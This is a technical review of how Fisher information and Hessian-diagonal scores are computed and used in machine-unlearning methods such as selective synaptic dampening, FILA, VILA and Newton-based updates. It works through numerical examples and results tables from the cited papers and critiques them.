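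The clearest difference was in the penalty strength. On the digits, squared batch gradients needed a penalty orders of magnitude stronger than the exact Fisher diagonal did, as we would expect when averaging removes most of the score. Copying the penalty strength from a paper that computed the diagonal differently could therefore make the penalty far too weak or too strong.

Computing the exact Fisher diagonal on 500 examples was the fastest option that worked well. It added about 41 seconds to training, compared with 190 for the empirical version on all the data. Van de Ven therefore recommends using fewer examples rather than a cruder formula.

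A score doesn't have to measure curvature to work well in continual learning. In *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, Liu and Chang (2026) trace the method's weakness to gradients that vanish when the model is confident and correct. Their formula uses the dataset's labels, so it describes the empirical Fisher. To fix the problem, they reverse the sign of every logit before computing the gradients.

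In the two-class example, this changes the squared gradient from (1 − p)² to p², which is 0.98 at a probability of 0.99 and 0.36 at 0.6. The confident example now counts more than the uncertain one, although its curvature is much lower. Liu and Chang report that the change significantly improves on the original method. The modified squared gradient may be a better guide to which parameters to protect, but it no longer approximates the Hessian.

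### Reusing the optimizer's squared gradients

Adam already stores a running average of the squared gradient for every parameter. After each batch, it typically multiplies the stored value by 0.999 and adds 0.001 times the square of the new batch gradient. Li and colleagues tested whether these stored values could replace the empirical Fisher diagonal. Calculating the diagonal took between 2.5 seconds and 14 hours in their experiments, while loading the stored values took less than a second.

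Stored squared gradients worked about as well overall as freshly computed ones in six settings, including pruning, merging models and choosing which parameters to fine-tune. They beat the simple baseline in every setting. When 75% of an image classifier's weights were pruned, the stored values did slightly worse than the fresh ones but much better than random deletion.

In Li and colleagues' continual-learning test on CIFAR-100, accuracy was 75.3% with rescaled stored values and 76.0% with fresh ones. Without rescaling, it fell to 61.5%, because averaging over batches had made the stored values too small for the penalty. Rescaling doesn't change how the parameters rank, since it multiplies every value by the same factor.

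The stored values also mix gradients from different stages of training. With a multiplier of 0.999, a gradient's weight falls to about 37% after 1,000 steps (Li and colleagues give 10,000, which seems to be an error). For a training set of 391 batches, 1,000 steps is about two and a half passes. Reducing the multiplier to 0.95 makes the average more recent, but the average then covers only about 20 batches, and accuracy in the CIFAR-100 test fell to 72.8%.

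The main limitation for unlearning is that these values describe the whole training set. They can't show which parameters matter for Jane Smith's photographs, so the developer still has to compute scores on the forget set and match their scale to that of the stored values. Developers also rarely publish the optimizer's values with a model, and training with plain stochastic gradient descent doesn't produce them.

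Li and colleagues compared two kinds of squared gradient with each other, but not with the Hessian. Their results support using the stored values in place of the empirical Fisher diagonal to save compute, but don't show how well either one measures curvature.

### Small and well-fitted forget sets

A forget set often contains few examples, and the model has usually fitted them well, both of which make the estimates worse. Suppose the set has 100 images, and a two-class model gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 on 99 of them and 0.6 on the other. If a parameter affects the model's logit equally for every image, the harder image contributes 20% of the total curvature but 94% of the total squared gradient. The empirical Fisher diagonal would then rank parameters mostly by their effect on that one image.

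Drawing one label per image from the model removes this bias but adds noise. Soen and Sun (2024) derive bounds on the variance of two common estimators in *Trade-Offs of Diagonal Fisher Information Matrix Estimators* and conclude that users should not neglect this variance. If the model gives one label a probability of 0.99 on all 100 images, there is a 37% chance that the program never draws the other label, which makes the estimate 0.0001 instead of 0.0099. If it draws that label twice, the estimate is about twice the true value. At a probability of 0.999, the chance of never drawing it rises to 90%.

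The noise is much smaller for a large dataset. If the model gives one label a probability of 0.99 on each of 50,000 images, the program draws the other label about 500 times, and the standard error falls to about 4% of the true value. A parameter that affects only a few images would still have a noisy score.

The exact Fisher diagonal avoids both the bias and the noise. For a small forget set and a ten-category classifier, it is so quick to compute that the faster versions save almost no time. Language models have too many possible outputs for the exact calculation, but averaging several sampled labels per example would reduce the noise.

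Squared gradients also distort comparisons between the forget set and the training set when the model fits one better than the other. If the model's probability for the correct label is 0.999 on the forget set and 0.99 on the training set, the ratio of their curvatures is about 0.1, but the ratio of their squared gradients is 0.01. Selective synaptic dampening compares such a ratio with a threshold, so a threshold that suits one measure may select far too many or too few parameters with the other.

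### What the unlearning methods compute

The original paper on elastic weight consolidation didn't specify how to compute the Fisher diagonal, and Kirkpatrick and colleagues released no official code. Van de Ven examined published code and found that two popular libraries, Avalanche and PyCIL, square batch gradients and use the dataset's labels. Van de Ven concludes that this is probably the most common version in continual learning. Anyone who reuses the libraries' scoring code for unlearning will get the same version.

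Some unlearning papers state their choice clearly. *DeepClean* (Shi, Ghalyan and colleagues, 2023) defines each parameter's score as its empirical Fisher diagonal entry on the forget set divided by its entry on the retain set. The method sets the parameters with the highest scores to zero, then trains only those parameters on the retain set.

*PrivacyCD* presents the Hessian as the theoretically correct measure, but its formula is the average squared gradient of the loss over a dataset. *PrivacyCD* acknowledges that the scores of single parameters are noisy and blends each one with the average for its layer. Blending can reduce the noise, but it doesn't correct the bias from using the dataset's labels.

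*Module-Aware Parameter-Efficient Machine Unlearning on Transformers* (2025) replaces the Hessian with the empirical Fisher diagonal in a second-order update, which divides a gradient by curvature. If all of a parameter's gradients halve while its curvature stays the same, a true second-order step also halves, but the substitute step doubles because its divisor, the average squared gradient, falls to a quarter. Kunstner and colleagues warn that this effect makes the step size hard to tune in training.

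The description of selective synaptic dampening is harder to interpret. Foster and colleagues write that the Fisher diagonal is "equivalent to the second derivative of the loss" and that first derivatives are enough to compute it. Their equation averages the squared gradient of the log probability of a whole dataset, but doesn't specify where the labels come from.

If the labels come from the model, this equation gives the Fisher diagonal. If they are the fixed labels in the dataset, it gives the square of the total gradient, which is zero for every parameter at the training minimum that Foster and colleagues assume. Any parameter with a nonzero forget-set gradient would then exceed the threshold, so the comparison with the training set would not narrow the selection. A programmer reproducing the method from the equation therefore has to choose the source of the labels and whether to square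 before averaging, and these choices can change which parameters the method selects.

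## Comparing the forget set with the rest of the training data

The weights with the highest scores on Jane Smith's photographs may detect edges, skin or eyes, which the model needs for every other photograph too. Changing such weights would make the model forget thousands of other people along with her.

Many unlearning methods rank weights by comparing each weight's score on the forget set with its score on the whole training set. Suppose one weight scores 8 × 10⁻⁵ on both, while another scores 5 × 10⁻⁵ on the forget set but only 2 × 10⁻⁶ on the whole training set. The first ranks higher on the forget set alone, but the second scores 25 times as high on the forget set as on the whole training set, so changing it should do much less harm to the model's performance on other data.

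### Selective synaptic dampening

Foster and colleagues begin with a deliberately crude rule, which sets a weight to zero whenever its Fisher score on the forget set is above zero. Most weights would meet that condition, so the rule would destroy the model. Selective synaptic dampening chooses fewer weights and shrinks them instead of deleting them:

1. After training, compute the score I(D) of every weight on the whole training set and store it. The developer can then discard the training data.
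2. When a deletion request arrives, compute the score I(F) of every weight on the forget set.
3. Select the weights for which I(F) > α I(D).
4. Multiply each selected weight by β = min(λ I(D)/I(F), 1).

The developer chooses α, which sets how specialised a weight must be before it is reduced, and λ, which sets how much of the weight remains. The developer does not train the model further afterwards.

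For example, suppose a weight of 0.5 has I(D) = 2 × 10⁻⁶ and I(F) = 5 × 10⁻⁵, with α = 10 and λ = 1. The ratio I(F)/I(D) is 25, which exceeds α, so the method selects the weight and multiplies it by β = 0.04, reducing it to 0.02. If I(F) were 1.6 × 10⁻⁵, the ratio would be 8 and the weight would stay at 0.5.

Foster and colleagues preferred shrinking to deletion because deletion treats a weight just over the threshold like one far above it. With these settings, though, shrinking differs little from deletion. Every selected weight has a ratio above 10 and so keeps less than a tenth of its value, while a weight with a ratio of 9.9 keeps all of it. The change would be gradual only if λ equaled α. For faces, they used α = 50 and λ = 0.1, which leaves less than 0.2% of each selected weight and is practically deletion.

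The paper's pseudocode also contains a mistake. It takes the smaller of the shrunken weight and the original weight, which for a negative weight is the original. Code copied from it would never shrink negative weights, so it is better to follow the formula for β.

Shrinking moves a weight towards zero, but retraining might move it away from zero. The ratio is related to the parameter shift only under restrictive conditions, and it has no sign, so it can't show the direction of the shift.

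### What the threshold can select

The training-set score I(D) includes the forget set. If I(D) and the forget-set score I(F) are both averages over single examples, and the forget set is a fraction p of the data, then I(D) is at least p times I(F). The ratio I(F)/I(D) therefore cannot exceed 1/p, however specialised the weight is.

When the forget set is one class of CIFAR-100, p is 1% and the highest possible ratio is 100. If the forget set is 5% of the data, the highest possible ratio is 20, and a weight has to score more than 19 times as high on the forget set as on the retain set to pass a threshold of 10. If the forget set is 10% of the data, no weight can pass that threshold, so the method does nothing.

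Foster and colleagues would ideally compare I(F) with the retain-set score I(R), but they write that I(R) must be recalculated for every request. They use I(D) instead, arguing that the two are nearly identical when the forget set is small. This is true of most weights, but not of the specialised ones the method is meant to find. For example, a weight used only for the forget set has I(R) = 0 and I(D) = p I(F).

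If the program squares each example's gradient separately, the developer can also avoid the recalculation by subtracting the forget set's share from the stored score.

### Accuracy and membership inference

Foster and colleagues tested the method on a ResNet-18 and on a vision transformer, a larger image classifier with 85 million parameters. The method changed only 1.7% of the weights to make a model forget the rocket class of CIFAR-100.

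They measured accuracy and ran a membership-inference attack, which guesses from a model's outputs whether an image was in its training set. The attack figure in the table is the percentage of forget-set images that the attack classed as training images. A good result is close to the retrained model's, which may be well above zero. CIFAR-20 contains the same images as CIFAR-100 but groups them into 20 broader classes, so rockets are classed as vehicles and babies as people.

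| Forget set (ResNet-18) | Measure, % | Original | Retrained | Dampened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 rockets | Retain accuracy | 76.27 | 72.83 | 74.54 |
| | Forget accuracy | 80.90 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | Attack | 93.40 | 1.04 | 2.20 |
| CIFAR-20 rockets | Retain accuracy | 82.54 | 81.54 | 82.43 |
| | Forget accuracy | 79.34 | 10.74 | 2.17 |
| | Attack | 89.40 | 3.85 | 10.80 |
| CIFAR-20 babies | Retain accuracy | 82.45 | 81.45 | 79.25 |
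| | Forget accuracy | 86.98 | 80.03 | 8.85 |
| | Attack | 90.40 | 44.82 | 1.40 |
| 100 random CIFAR-10 images | Retain accuracy | 90.71 | 91.45 | 88.68 |
| | Forget accuracy | 95.30 | 94.10 | 93.61 |
| | Attack | 75.78 | 74.22 | 72.65 |

The method came close to retraining when the forget set was the whole rocket class, but it did badly when the forget set was pictures of babies. A model retrained without those pictures still classed 80% of babies as people, because it had learned from pictures of other people. The dampened model classed only 9% of them as people, so dampening had removed far more than retraining would have. On the vision transformer, the same test gave a result close to retraining, with an accuracy on babies of 94.10% against 93.23% after retraining.

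The vision transformer had the opposite problem with electrical devices, one of the broad classes of CIFAR-20. After dampening, it still labelled 53.5% of them correctly, whereas the retrained model got none right. The attack figure was 1.3%, lower than the retrained model's 9.8%, so a developer who ran only the attack would have thought the unlearning had worked.

The last test is hard to interpret because the original model was about as close to the retrained one as the dampened model was. The attack figures for the original and dampened models differ from the retrained model's by 1.56 and 1.57 points. Dampening also lowered accuracy on the retained data by two points on average, with a standard deviation of 3.36. On the vision transformer, leaving the model unchanged was clearly better by the attack measure. The original model scored 90.8%, close to the retrained model's 91.8%, while the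 dampened model scored 85.5%.

Randomly chosen images are difficult for any method that compares scores. The model mostly uses the same weights for one picture of a ship as for the thousands of others, so few weights stand out. Foster and colleagues mention this overlap and suggest further work on it.

### Computing time and Fisher forgetting

Foster and colleagues report that, for the rockets in CIFAR-100, selective synaptic dampening took 120 seconds, retraining took 1,805, and Fisher forgetting, the noise method of Golatkar and colleagues, took 28,744 (about eight hours). These totals include loading and evaluating the model, which take about 111 seconds even without any edits. Dampening itself therefore took only about nine seconds, and retraining took nearly 200 times as long. Both figures are rough because the loading time varies by several seconds.

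In a similar test on CIFAR-20, the pass over the full training set took 84% of the method's own computing time. Later requests don't need that pass, so each should take a second or two on a network of this size.

Fisher forgetting uses a score from only one side of the comparison. *Evaluating Machine Unlearning via Epistemic Uncertainty* (2022) gives its formula, which for a single weight with a diagonal score is

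θ′ = θ + (a / I(R))^(1/4) n,

where n is a random number from the standard normal distribution and a sets the overall amount of noise. A weight whose retain-set score is 10,000 times lower gets ten times as much noise. This protects the weights that the retained data depend on. But if the forget set is small, the retain-set scores are almost the same whoever asks for deletion, so the noise for Jane Smith falls mostly on the same weights as the noise for anyone else.

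In the tests by Foster and colleagues, Fisher forgetting reduced retain accuracy to 1.2% on CIFAR-100 and 5.2% on the CIFAR-20 rockets, about the same as guessing. In the original experiments by Golatkar and colleagues, error on new faces rose by only a few percentage points. The amount of noise is adjustable, so a poor setting may explain part of the difference. However, Foster and colleagues cite another group that also found the method slow and damaging.

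### Choosing α and λ

Foster and colleagues chose α and λ by running 50 trials of an automatic search on two of the classes, then reused the values for the other classes. For the ResNet-18, they used α = 10 and λ = 1 on all the CIFAR tests. For the vision transformer, they used α = 5 to forget whole classes and α = 25 to forget parts of classes.

The reused settings failed badly in one case, the baby class of CIFAR-100, where forgetting with α = 10 cut the ResNet-18's retain accuracy from 76.4% to 44.1%. Doubling α raised it to 73.0%, compared with 73.1% for the retrained model, and accuracy on the baby class stayed at zero.

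A developer could catch that kind of failure by testing the model on retained classes. The result for babies in CIFAR-20 is more worrying, because retain accuracy fell by only three points and a developer would need a retrained model for comparison to see that a forget accuracy of 9% was far too low. Foster and colleagues suggest estimating α and λ from the losses on the forget set, but leave this to future work.

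### Resetting weights before training

Fine-tuning on the retain set, an obvious way to unlearn, may barely change the weights. When the forget set is small, the average gradient on the retain set is tiny at a minimum of the training loss.

In *Unlearning with Fisher Masking*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2023) used Fisher information to find weights that are important for unlearning, then masked them (switched them off) before fine-tuning. They report that masking alone removed the forget set almost completely and kept most of the performance on the retained data, and that fine-tuning was more stable than with other unlearning methods.

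DeepClean, by Shi and colleagues, also resets weights before training them, but it chooses the weights by the ratio I(F)/I(R), which has no upper limit. They could therefore test it on a random 10% of the training data, for which the dampening rule with α = 10 would select nothing. But DeepClean needs the retain set for every request, whereas selective synaptic dampening needs only the stored scores.

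### Averaging scores within a layer

To reduce the noise in single-weight scores, *PrivacyCD* blends every weight's forget-set score with the average for its layer:

I(adjusted) = (1 − b) I(F) + b I(layer).

The method selects a weight if its adjusted score is more than α times its own retain-set score, then multiplies it by

1 − λ min(I(adjusted)/I(R), 1).

If α is at least 1, which a test for specialised weights requires, every selected weight has a ratio above 1. The minimum is then always 1, and the method multiplies every selected weight by 1 − λ. The comparison therefore determines which weights change, but not by how much.

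To support the blending, the paper proves that, under its assumptions about noise, some value of b gives a lower total squared error than the unblended scores do. But blending doesn't change the ranking by forget-set score within a layer, because it scales all the layer's scores equally and adds the same amount to each.

The adjustment changes the comparison with the retain set, sometimes for the worse. Suppose the layer's average forget-set score is 10⁻⁵ and b is 0.1. A weight whose own forget-set score is zero still gets an adjusted score of 10⁻⁶. If its retain-set score is 10⁻⁸, the ratio is 100 and the method selects it. Weights are most at risk of being wrongly selected when their gradients on the retained data are very small, which may happen because the model already predicts the relevant answers with confidence.

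Unlike most networks, the student-assessment models in the paper store a separate list of numbers for each student. The model uses that list only for that student's answers, so the developer could delete it without calculating any scores. The scores matter for the shared part of the network, which mixes the influence of different students. In experiments on three datasets of student answers, the method outperformed the other unlearning methods on the paper's main measures.

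### The retained data define the target

The same forget set can lead a developer to select different parameters, depending on what they compare it with. *Open Vocabulary Domain Unlearning* (2026) aims to make a model forget a visual style while still recognising the same kinds of object. Its forget and retain sets therefore contain the same classes in different styles. Weights that recognise the objects are active on both sets, so the comparison singles out weights that respond to the unwanted style.

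The paper uses this comparison as a baseline and credits the mask to Liu and colleagues. It normalises the difference between the scores so that the result approaches 1 for weights that matter only for the forget set and is zero or negative for weights that encode the shared classes. Unlearning then raises the loss on the forget set and lowers it on the retain set, but changes only the weights whose normalised difference is above a threshold. The original mask instead removed the weights before unlearning.

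*MMUnlearner* (2025) applies the idea to models that handle both pictures and text. It aims to stop a model from recognising a person in pictures while keeping its ability to answer questions about them from text. The forget set therefore contains questions about pictures of that person, and the preserved set includes text-only questions about the same person and questions about other people. For each weight, the method divides the Fisher score on the forget set by the score on the preserved set, and it updates only the weights whose ratio is above a threshold.

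However, its formula as printed averages the gradients over each dataset before squaring them. If the two datasets make up all the training data and the model is at a minimum, their total gradients are equal and opposite for every weight, so the ratio of the squares is the same for every weight and can't select any of them. In practice the ratios will vary, because real models stop short of the minimum and the preserved set is usually only a sample, but some of that variation reflects where training happened to stop. Squaring each example's gradient before averaging avoids the problem.

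### A relative Fisher score for language models

Training every weight in a large language model takes a lot of compute, so developers often use low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA freezes a weight matrix W and adds the product of two much smaller matrices, B and A, which together form an adapter. Developers train only the adapter, which usually starts from random values chosen so that BA is zero and the model's behaviour is initially unchanged.

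Cha, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs*, start the adapter from the existing weights instead. Their method, FILA, computes the relative Fisher score I(F)/I(R) for every weight, with squared gradients on the actual text. It then looks for the adapter that minimises

Σ [relative score × (W − BA)]²,

where the sum covers all the weights in the matrix. The adapter therefore reproduces W most closely where the forget set matters most. FILA subtracts BA from the frozen matrix, so the model initially behaves as before, and unlearning then trains only the adapter.

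The exact minimisation is slow, so FILA gives all the weights in a row the same importance, the square root of the sum of their relative scores. This is much coarser than a score for each parameter. In a row of 4,096 weights, a single weight with a relative score of 10,000 would add more to the sum than all the others combined if they each scored 1. Its score may be that high only because its gradient on the retained text was tiny.

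Cha and colleagues tested FILA on three GPT-Neo language models that had each memorised passages of their training text. The task was to forget 32 of these passages. They used two losses. Gradient difference raises the loss on the forgotten text and lowers it on the retained text. Their own inverted hinge loss replaces the term for the forgotten text with a bounded one, which lowers the probability of the correct next token and raises that of the most likely alternative.

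The table gives the number of passes over the forget set before the model met the criteria for forgetting, and its perplexity on general text afterwards. Lower is better for both.

| Model | Perplexity before | Loss | Passes, random start | Perplexity, random start | Passes, FILA | Perplexity, FILA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 17.8 | Gradient difference | 8.6 | 129.4 | 7.4 | 89.5 |
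| 125 million | 17.8 | Inverted hinge | 11.4 | 32.9 | 6.0 | 24.0 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.5 | Gradient difference | 19.3 | 31.8 | 7.8 | 54.5 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.5 | Inverted hinge | 20.0 | 14.9 | 13.0 | 14.7 |
| 2.7 billion | 10.4 | Gradient difference | 14.0 | 61.1 | 6.8 | 68.7 |
| 2.7 billion | 10.4 | Inverted hinge | 17.8 | 22.2 | 10.3 | 16.0 |

FILA sped up forgetting every time, but with gradient difference it made the two larger models worse at predicting general text. Cha and colleagues explain that FILA speeds up all the effects of the loss, including the damage. If FILA had separated the memorised passages from the rest of the model's knowledge, we would expect less damage whichever loss they used.

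Training all the weights with the inverted hinge loss did better still, with perplexities of 18.1, 11.0 and 10.7, all lower than with FILA. These experiments give little support to the idea that confining changes to weights chosen by a Fisher ratio protects other knowledge. The benefit of an adapter is that it has only about 1% as many trainable weights. Because the table compares FILA with a randomly initialized adapter, the effect of the Fisher scores can't be separated from that of building the adapter out of existing weights.

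### Subtracting the average gradient

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Fisher Information Estimation and Efficiency for LoRA-based LLM Unlearning*, object that FILA treats the average squared gradient as a variance. The two are equal only if the average gradient is zero, which is generally false on a forget set. Their method, VILA, subtracts the square of the average gradient:

score = average of g² − (average of g)².

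It then divides the forget-set score by the retain-set score and builds the adapter as FILA does.

It isn't clear that VILA's subtraction improves the score. If a parameter's gradient is 0.3 on every example in the forget set, the gradient's variance is zero, and so is the parameter's VILA score. The subtraction removes the average gradient, which is the part of the score most closely connected to the parameter shift. It also doesn't make the score a measure of curvature, because the labels still come from the data.

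The experiments are more favourable. Kim and colleagues used TOFU, a benchmark in which a language model learns question-and-answer pairs about 200 invented authors and then has to forget 1%, 5% or 10% of them. A statistical test compares the unlearned model with a retrained one, and the results appear to be logarithms of the test's p-value, so zero is the best possible score. The table averages these scores over the three forget sets for Phi-1.5B, a model with about 1.5 billion parameters. The third loss, negative preference optimisation, is a more stable variant of raising the loss on the forgotten text.

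| How the adapter starts | Gradient difference | Negative preference | Inverted hinge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random values | −9.38 | −6.81 | −8.96 |
| Average squared gradient (FILA) | −8.75 | −5.70 | −3.12 |
| Variance, from all weights | −6.81 | −4.68 | −0.95 |
| Variance, from adapter gradients (VILA) | −7.32 | −5.55 | −1.28 |
| Size of the average gradient | −7.45 | −6.00 | −3.27 |
| Average size of the gradient | −7.35 | −5.59 | −3.31 |

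Each score in the table is a forget-set value divided by a retain-set value. The variance computed from all the weights did best with every loss, so the subtraction seems to help. VILA was clearly better than the simpler alternatives only with the inverted hinge loss. Kim and colleagues report a larger lead with negative preference optimisation, but the VILA results in that part of their table are identical to those for the inverted hinge loss, which looks like a copying error. The value above comes from their main comparison.

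At an exact minimum, the score in the fifth row, the size of the average gradient, would give every weight the same ratio, for the same reason that undermines the formula in *MMUnlearner*. The adapter would so start from the largest patterns in each weight matrix, regardless of the forget set. The models here were probably not at an exact minimum, but with gradient difference this score did almost as well as VILA. The precise importance of each weight may therefore matter less than the method implies.

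VILA had a clearer advantage on a benchmark for forgetting books. Kim and colleagues kept only models that retained at least 95% of their original usefulness. Training an ordinary adapter with negative preference optimisation reduced a measure of word-for-word recall from 85.5 to 14.3. Recall fell to 2.8 with VILA but stayed at 85.0 with FILA. They found that any FILA setting that removed the books also reduced the model's usefulness below this limit.

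### The cost on a large model

Kim and colleagues developed VILA partly to save computation. FILA needs gradients for every weight in the model. VILA attaches a randomly initialized adapter and computes gradients only for the adapter's matrices, B and A, then multiplies their variances to estimate the variance for the model's weight matrix, W. On Llama 2-7B, VILA's scores take up 0.3 gigabytes, compared with 25 gigabytes for FILA's.

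The table gives the total time in GPU hours, where one GPU hour is one graphics processor running for an hour.

| Method | Forget 1% | Forget 5% | Forget 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on TOFU | 2.28 | 2.18 | 2.08 |
| FILA | 0.27 | 1.27 | 9.22 |
| VILA | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.36 |

For the largest forget set, FILA took more than four times as long as the retraining it was meant to avoid. This is probably due more to the implementation than to the method. If retraining took five passes over the data, as training did in the experiments by Cha and colleagues, a single pass takes about half a GPU hour, and computing all the gradients once shouldn't take much longer. The time also increased sevenfold when the forget set doubled, which the extra data alone can't explain.

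The proof behind VILA's shortcut assumes that the changes to B and A are independent, which is unlikely because backpropagation computes both from the same gradient of W. In the ablation on Phi-1.5B, using the shortcut without the variance correction gave averages of −8.44, −6.02 and −2.30 for the three losses, close to FILA's results. The rough estimate of the scores did about as well as the careful one. This supports using the faster shortcut, but it again suggests that the adapter doesn't depend much on exact scores.

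In *Representation-Guided Parameter-Efficient LLM Unlearning* (2026), Xiao, Mo and colleagues abandon importance scores for individual weights. They argue that each weight in a language model helps represent many unrelated concepts, so no score can cleanly separate the weights for the forget set from the rest. Their method instead analyses each layer's outputs and needs no gradients to set up the adapter. On Llama 2-7B, setup took about 0.5 GPU hours for every size of forget set, or around 0.1 with a faster approximation. In the same comparison, FILA took 23.3 hours for the largest forget set and VILA took 0.81.

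### Combining gradients from both sets

Another way to contrast the two sets is to keep the sign of the forget-set gradient, which squaring discards. *Lacuna Inc. at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025), an entry in a competition on unlearning for language models, changes each weight in proportion to

g(F) / (I(R) + 0.001).

This is close to the parameter-shift formula, but uses squared gradients instead of the retain-set curvature. The update as printed subtracts this quantity, so it raises the forget-set loss only if the code has already reversed the sign of that loss.

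The constant 0.001 prevents division by zero, but it can also stop the retain-set scores from affecting the update. If those scores are around 2 × 10⁻⁶, as in the worked example for dampening, the denominator is almost exactly 0.001 for every weight, so the update depends on the forget-set gradient alone. The scores may well be this small, because the program averages gradients over each batch before squaring them.

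*WAGLE* uses both gradients and no squared ones. Its score for a weight is

θ g(F) − g(F) g(R) / γ,

where γ is a constant in place of the retain loss's curvature. Unlearning then changes only the weights with the highest scores. Take a weight of 0.5 with a forget-set gradient of 0.2, and let γ be 0.1. If the retain-set gradient is 0.04, the score is 0.02. If it is −0.04, the score is 0.18. The second term favours weights for which the two losses pull in opposite directions, because a step that raises the forget-set loss then lowers the retain-set loss.

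At a minimum of the total loss, where the summed gradients satisfy g(R) = −g(F), the score becomes

θ g(F) + g(F)² / γ.

The retain set no longer appears in the formula. It adds information only if the model is not at the minimum, or if the retained text differs from the text used in training. The second condition often holds for language models, because developers often lack access to the original training data and use a general collection such as Wikipedia text instead.

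## What a diagonal leaves out

The Hessian diagonal describes the effect of changing one parameter while holding all the others fixed. Unlearning usually changes thousands of parameters at once, so even an exact diagonal can be misleading.

### Two parameters that do one job

Suppose a model uses two parameters only through their sum, and its loss is

(k/2)(a + b − 1)².

All four entries of the Hessian equal k, so the diagonal gives each parameter a curvature of k. When both parameters move a distance d from a minimum, where a + b = 1, their separate estimates add up to a loss increase of kd². If a goes up and b goes down, a + b stays at 1 and the loss doesn't change, however large d is. If both go up, the loss rises by 2kd², twice the estimate.

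The same error affects any method that scores a group of parameters by adding up their individual scores. If a and b are both 0.5, deleting either one raises the loss by k/8, so the scores add up to k/4. Deleting both raises the loss by k/2, twice that sum. If a is 2 and b is −1, the model makes the same predictions and has the same Hessian, but deleting a raises the loss by 2k and deleting b raises it by k/2. Deleting both still raises the loss by only k/2, a fifth of the sum.

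The error can be much bigger in large networks, which have many parameters that can stand in for one another. If 1,000 parameters of 0.001 each add up to 1, deleting one of them raises the loss by k/2,000,000. The thousand scores add up to k/2,000, but deleting all the parameters raises the loss by k/2, a thousand times as much. If a network recognises Jane Smith with 1,000 weights that work like this, each could have a very low pruning score.

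Redundancy also makes the parameter shift ambiguous. Suppose that without the forget set the best value of a + b is 0.8 instead of 1. Retraining could lower a by 0.2, or b by 0.2, or each by 0.1, and the loss would be the same. The outcome depends on the starting values and the path of training, so there is no single right answer as to which parameter depends on the forget set.

Dividing each gradient by its diagonal entry doesn't find any of these solutions. Each parameter has a gradient of 0.2k, so each moves down by 0.2 and the sum falls to 0.6, as far from 0.8 as before. With 1,000 such parameters, the sum would fall by 200.

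### How much of the Hessian lies on the diagonal

Podorozhny measures the diagonal's share of the Hessian as

ρ = Σᵢ Hᵢᵢ² / Σᵢⱼ Hᵢⱼ²,

where the lower sum covers every entry. The share is 1 if no parameters interact. It is ½ for the two parameters above and 1/1,000 for the thousand.

The table gives the share for several networks late in training. Each network stores a single signal, image or three-dimensional shape. SIREN, WIRE and FINER differ mainly in their activation functions. The last column gives the percentage of eigenvalues that are clearly negative, meaning below zero by more than 0.1% of the largest eigenvalue.

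| Network | What it stores | Diagonal's share | Negative eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIREN type, 35,000 parameters | Signal with six frequencies | 4% | 92% |
| SIREN | Image | 9% | 9% |
| WIRE | Image | 65% | 0% |
| FINER | Image | 98% | 19% |
| SIREN | Shape | 6% | 67% |
| FINER | Shape | 58% | 68% |

The share varies widely between architectures, and for FINER it also depends on the task. None of these networks is a classifier or a language model, so we can't use this range to predict the share for a ResNet-18. Elsayed and colleagues did study classifiers, but they measured second derivatives with respect to the units' inputs, not the weights. Their ratio is also the square root of this share.

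The share can be low even when each interaction is weak. In a network of 35,000 parameters with equal curvature, each parameter has 34,999 interactions, so interactions only 2.6% as large as a diagonal entry reduce the share to 4%. The share doesn't depend on the signs of the interactions, but the error in the diagonal's prediction does. If the interactions are all positive, moving every parameter up by the same amount raises the loss about 900 times as much as the diagonal predicts. If their signs are random, they mostly cancel, and the prediction for the same move is typically only about 4% off.

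Podorozhny's results include examples of both kinds. Adam rescales each parameter separately using its squared gradients. This reduced the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the magnitude of the lowest by a factor of 372 for the SIREN shape network, which has a share of 6%, but by a factor of only 1.3 for an artificial test function with a share of 2%.

*Towards Quantifying the Hessian Structure of Neural Networks* (2025) proves that in linear classifiers with random weights, interactions between weights for different categories become negligible as the number of categories grows. *How Does Orthogonalization Adapt to the Neural Network Hessian Structure?* (2026) finds a related pattern between the rows of weight matrices in three language models, also with random weights. These results would justify ignoring interactions between groups of weights, but a diagonal also drops the interactions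 inside each group.

### Flat and negative directions

The two-parameter Hessian has an eigenvalue of 2k for moving a and b together and zero for moving them in opposite directions. A Newton step divides the slope along each direction by that direction's eigenvalue, which is impossible when the eigenvalue is zero.

Very small eigenvalues are almost as bad. If the slope along a direction is 0.001 and the curvature is 0.000001, the Newton step has a length of 1,000, far outside the region where the quadratic approximation is accurate. A negative eigenvalue reverses the step, so with a slope of 1 and a curvature of −2, Newton's method moves half a unit uphill, towards a maximum.

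In *How to Cure Newton for Unlearning Neural Networks?*, Bui, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier with 20,728 parameters on pictures of clothing in ten categories and found that many of its Hessian's eigenvalues were zero or close to it. They found a similar concentration near zero in the language model Llama 2-7B, along with some negative eigenvalues.

Bui and colleagues then tried to make the classifier forget one category, using two standard ways of handling a Hessian that has no inverse. The pseudo-inverse skips eigenvalues that are exactly zero but still divides by the tiny ones. Damping adds a constant, here 0.001, to every eigenvalue before dividing. The table compares these with their own methods, CuReNU and CuReNUS. Accuracies are percentages, averaged over three runs.

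| Method | Length of the update | Accuracy on forget set | Accuracy on retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 85.96 | 89.86 |
| Retraining | – | 0.00 | 91.21 |
| Newton, pseudo-inverse | 3,709 | 1.44 | 8.86 |
| Newton, damped | 839 | 0.52 | 10.07 |
| CuReNU | 0.36 | 1.37 | 88.65 |
| CuReNUS | 0.38 | 0.14 | 90.88 |

Both standard repairs destroyed the model, leaving it no better than guessing on the retained categories.

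The remedy is to increase the damping with the length of the step. CuReNU does this by adding a penalty of (L/6)‖s‖³ to the quadratic approximation, where s is the step, ‖s‖ is its length and L is a constant. This has the same effect as adding L‖s‖/2 to every eigenvalue. The method also requires every eigenvalue to be positive after damping.

For example, in a single direction with a slope of 0.001 and no curvature, fixed damping of 0.001 gives a step of length 1. With L = 5, the value used for the clothing classifier, the damping is 2.5 times the step length, and the step shrinks to 0.02. The developer still has to choose L. It ranged from 5 to 400 across the experiments, although Bui and colleagues report that the results were not very sensitive to it.

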